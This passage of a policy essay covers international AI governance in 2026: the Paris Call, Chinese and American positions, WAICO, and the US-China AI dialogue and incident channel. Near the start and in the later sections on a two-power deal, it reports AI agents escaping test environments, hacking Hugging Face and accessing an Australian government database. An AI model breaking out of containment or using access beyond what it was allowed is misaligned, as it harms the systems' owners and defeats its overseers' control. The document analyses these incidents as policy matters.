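Other developers would want to know quickly how the model got out, since theirs might do the same. The company has accepted that sharing such information is valuable, but it has no deadline and no agreed place to report. It has promised to disclose known risks, also without a deadline. An independent evaluator could examine the model if the company considered this appropriate and existing arrangements allowed it.

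If the managers kept quiet, an employee in France could use the whistleblower channel the French government has promised. Employees in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not rely on that promise because the US government has not signed.

EU law fills some of these gaps. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to companies that did not sign the Paris Call, such as Google and Meta.

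### The case for a small group, and the case against it

The organisers believe that no government, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, and that results are needed quickly. A small group can start with willing governments and companies and let others join later. No outsider can block it the way Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons. Including companies also makes sense because they have the models and usually learn of an incident first. In a statement on the day, Macron said the participants had agreed on better independent and public evaluation, faster sharing of alerts and more responsibility for developers.

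The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) replied that the declaration lacks force. CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. The Paris Call sets no such lines, no shared limits on risk and no deadlines. Its strongest-sounding passage, a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", applies to standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has no such standards.

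The organisers have the better argument on testing methods and alerts. Two companies that warn each other of a vulnerability are both safer, even if a third refuses to take part. But a company that stops development at a dangerous point may lose customers to one that carries on, so a voluntary group without Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would have trouble enforcing limits on development even if its members wanted them.

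What happened after the Seoul summit supports the critics' argument about deadlines. Several companies published their frameworks shortly before the Paris summit because they had promised to do so by then, and outsiders could see which companies were late. The Paris Call sets no comparable deadline that outsiders could check.

### Geneva in 2027

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach governments that the Paris Call did not, if they agree to it.

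Switzerland is to host the next summit in the main series, in Geneva in 2027. This summit is separate from the UN's Global Dialogue. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, may give human rights and democracy more attention than India did. It was not on either of the first two lists of Paris Call signatories.

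## The United States and China: rival positions and a narrow understanding

The United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call. Their companies build most of the leading AI models, so a worldwide limit on the technology would achieve little without the two countries. Their governments have clashed over AI at the UN since 2025, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about its risks and to open a channel for AI incidents.

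### China's case for equality between states

Two weeks before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping announced the principles that still guide Chinese policy abroad. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or "social system". The phrase covers one-party rule, so China is also asking other governments not to make access to AI depend on how a country is governed.

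The rest of the Chinese position follows from the claim that every state has an equal right to AI. In this view, export controls that keep chips from some states are unjust, and China opposes "unilateral coercive measures" and exclusive groups. Countries that start far behind need open-source models and outside help to benefit much from the right. China also wants foreign suppliers to obey local law and respect local sovereignty, and any new international institution for AI to come out of discussions at the UN, where every state has a voice. Developing countries that want help with AI will find little to object to in these positions.

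The Initiative also asks developers to test their systems according to risk, protect personal data, avoid discrimination and keep AI under human control. It does not contain the phrase "human rights".

Premier Li Qiang added a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the United States published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan has 13 points and is more practical than the Initiative, covering computing centres, electricity, shared data and technical standards. China also used it to back the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later. In September 2026 Chinese authorities published the third version of a domestic framework that classifies AI risks and recommends countermeasures, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). By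 then Chinese officials were also concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, an expert at the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference in 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". The proposal did not win formal approval that year.

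On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Indonesia and Pakistan are among the larger Asian signatories.

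Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out that the new body, WAICO, lies outside the UN system. This seems inconsistent with China's position that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China can reply that UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, that a body for training and technical cooperation does not compete with UN rule-making, and that WAICO is open to all states, unlike the Western groups China criticises. But only about 15 per cent of UN members have signed, and China, as host, will have much more influence in WAICO than it has in the 193-member General Assembly. WAICO's value to its members will depend on how much money and computing power China provides.

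### The United States before and after 2025

Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty, led the General Assembly's first AI resolution and promoted voluntary rules for military AI. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) presented as a continuation of his policy of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to suppress free speech unlawfully and from removing people from the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

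The United States has sought to limit China's access to advanced chips. President Biden imposed the first broad controls on exporting them to China in October 2022, and President Trump has kept the basic approach.

Trump's main change was to abandon the search for shared rules. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in July 2025 his government published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan calls for faster innovation, more data centres and power supplies, and sales of American chips, models and software to allies so that they do not depend on rivals. Its section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies says that too many governance efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards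 for face recognition and surveillance.

American officials have since argued more bluntly against international oversight, as Michael Kratsios did in the Security Council. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

One argument for this position is that international rules take years to negotiate, while models change within months. Another is that a worldwide regulator would answer to governments rather than voters, and many of those governments censor their own citizens. If such a body decided which models were acceptable, China and Russia would have a say in what an American chatbot may tell Americans. That danger is real for rules about content, but much smaller for a shared method of testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

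### Three words with different meanings

The Chinese Initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. In a December 2021 white paper, China's government described its political system as "whole-process people's democracy", in which the Communist Party leads and people take part through consultation and indirect elections. Voters cannot remove the party from power. Chinese officials also speak of making international relations more democratic, by which they mean giving states a more equal say. For the Trump administration, democracy in AI policy mostly means that elected American leaders decide, without direction from international officials.

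Chinese diplomats stress development when they discuss rights, and the Initiative gives most weight to countries' equal right to develop and use AI. The American plan concentrates on free speech and calls for developers to build AI with it in mind. It contains much less on discrimination or privacy, which were prominent in Biden's order.

China's National Security Law of 2015 defines security as the absence of threats to the state's political power, which it lists first, and to its sovereignty, unity, people's welfare and other major interests. Abroad, China uses "security" to mean peace between states, as in its central government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which favours international AI security mechanisms with broad participation. The American government uses the word mainly to mean keeping a technological lead over China and protecting its own networks and weapons.

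A promise to develop AI in line with democracy, rights and security would therefore commit each government to roughly what it already does.

### Chinese practice

China regulates AI companies quite strictly. Rules in force since June 2025 require businesses that use face recognition to identify people to offer an alternative if one can serve the same purpose. The rules also ban face recognition cameras in hotel rooms and public toilets. Companies that mishandle personal data can face heavy fines.

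The Chinese state is much freer. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office found that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, and described extensive electronic surveillance there. Human Rights Watch had earlier reverse-engineered a police app used in the region and found that the system behind it flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity.

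China also controls what models may say. Developers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they had to prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It also had to answer most of a second set on subjects such as China's political system, so developers could not simply block all political questions.

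The political scientist Steven Feldstein found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Buyers included democracies, and a traffic camera system can be legitimate. But the Initiative's only guidance to exporters is to respect the customer's sovereignty and laws, which does not protect opponents where the law allows the police to track them.

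China argues that every government restricts dangerous content, that surveillance has helped it fight crime and terrorism, and that foreigners use rights as a pretext for holding back its development. It has a point about selective criticism, and some American restrictions do serve commercial ends. But with these arguments China does not answer the complaint of the people under surveillance, who have no independent court or free press to turn to.

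### American practice

The United States rejects outside supervision of its AI companies but has begun supervising them itself. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents Trump's executive order of June 2026 as promoting innovation and strengthening cyber defence. The order called for a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government has not published its review criteria, according to ThePrint.

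Officials can reasonably say that a model able to hack into power stations is a matter for the national government, and that Congress and American courts can check the executive. Secret criteria make such checks difficult, because companies cannot tell whether the government has delayed a model because it is dangerous or because its maker has displeased officials.

The dispute with Anthropic over military use raises a similar worry. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government argues that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that a company able to influence its models could interfere with an operation. In September 2026, a federal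 appeals court accepted the security argument by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A Chinese developer seems very unlikely to sue its own country's military over such a condition, and even less likely to win.

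American chip controls also have a mixed record as a security policy. The government argues that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces and surveillance, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. That fee does not reduce any danger the chips pose. In November 2026 the government extended the controls to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The controls restrict access for Chinese universities and hospitals as well as the army.

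### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) concluded that the results were modest. One problem was that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch described in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The governments also had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the meeting partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

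In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. The statement covers only the final decision, so software could still analyze radar data, assess whether missiles are incoming and recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to decide.

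Trump and Xi revived the talks at a summit in May 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the American side. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate announcements side by side. The wording is almost identical, but the White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China wrote "in" November.

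According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. It adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but that passage does not mention AI.

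The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes these statements to Xi alone and does not mention military AI or the dialogue due that month. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

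Bessent made a more specific claim the next day, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

| Meeting | What was reportedly agreed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
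| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists of results |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" as the shared name for AI | The White House only |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People always take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview only |

Bessent gave two versions of the agreement. In one, people take part in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may begin without a person being involved. An officer who launched a thousand drones would satisfy the second version even if the drones then chose every target. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and China has long said that people must make the final decisions in war, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has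 explained how the understanding would work.

### Why both can accept "human control"

Xi used the phrase in Washington as well as in Shenzhen. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he called on the two countries to ensure that AI develops "always under human control". The same day, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Neither government resists the phrase, presumably because it limits what machines may do but leaves open which people control them, what those people may order and who can remove them from office.

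For China, human control can mean control by the party and the state. The Initiative applies the requirement to organisations that develop AI, so it restrains companies but not the police. US officials can interpret human control as control by American commanders and companies under American law. Neither interpretation requires international inspectors, elections or courts.

The Xinjiang policing system shows that human control of AI does not by itself protect the people it is used on. Officials chose what the software should look for, the software flagged people, and officers decided whom to question and detain. By the usual standard, people controlled the system at every important step. A person is also in control when a censor uses AI to remove reports of election fraud. If governments had perfect control over such systems, the people they target might be worse off.

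In a democracy, citizens must also be able to find out what officials do with AI and vote them out for it. A duty to keep a person in charge does not give citizens that ability, and it does not meet the conditions human rights law sets for limiting a right.

The phrase still has some value for rights. A man detained on the order of an automated system alone would face the same accountability gap as the victims of an autonomous weapon, and keeping people in charge helps to close that gap. The phrase also addresses loss of control, which threatens people in both countries. Diplomats who want more than this will have to write it into the text separately, and China will be difficult to reach agreement with on those additions.

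### The case for a two-power deal

The Center on International Cooperation, summarising the findings of the UN's scientific panel, reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese port's computers instead, Chinese officials would have seen an attack coming from the United States and might have taken it for a government operation. With a message through the incident channel, they could learn what had happened and how to block the intrusion before they retaliated.

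The United States and China can arrange to share warnings about AI far more quickly than 193 governments can. They have jurisdiction over most of the companies concerned, and they don't need to agree about free speech to do it. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two countries to go further by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research, which might make it easier to slow AI development together.

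The channel announced in September falls far short of that. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. To use it in the case of the port, the American government would first have to learn from the company about the escape, then admit a dangerous weakness to its main rival. China would have to believe the explanation. Past channels have failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

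Other governments have a more basic objection, because incidents also affect countries besides these two. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia is a close American ally and can expect Washington to warn it. A country without such ties has no assurance that either power would do so, though its hospitals and banks may run on American or Chinese models. If the two powers also defined what counts as an incident, other countries would have to accept a definition written to suit the AI companies' home governments.

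The nuclear precedent supports both sides of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the rest of the world benefited from the lower risk of war without taking part in the arrangement. Five years later they led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has since joined. But the treaty permanently divides its members into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, the kind of arrangement Pakistan warned against when it spoke of gatekeeping in AI.

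The understanding also omits human rights, and the two governments have little incentive to add them. Each could accuse the other of abuses, and a dispute over Xinjiang or mass surveillance could end the talks. Leaving rights out is defensible for an emergency line between two nuclear powers. It would be a serious omission if the two governments went on to write standards for everyone, because journalists, demonstrators and minorities would then depend on rules written without them in mind.

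Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are expected to be a main subject. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported from their last meeting that they have yet to settle their differences over AI chips and export controls.
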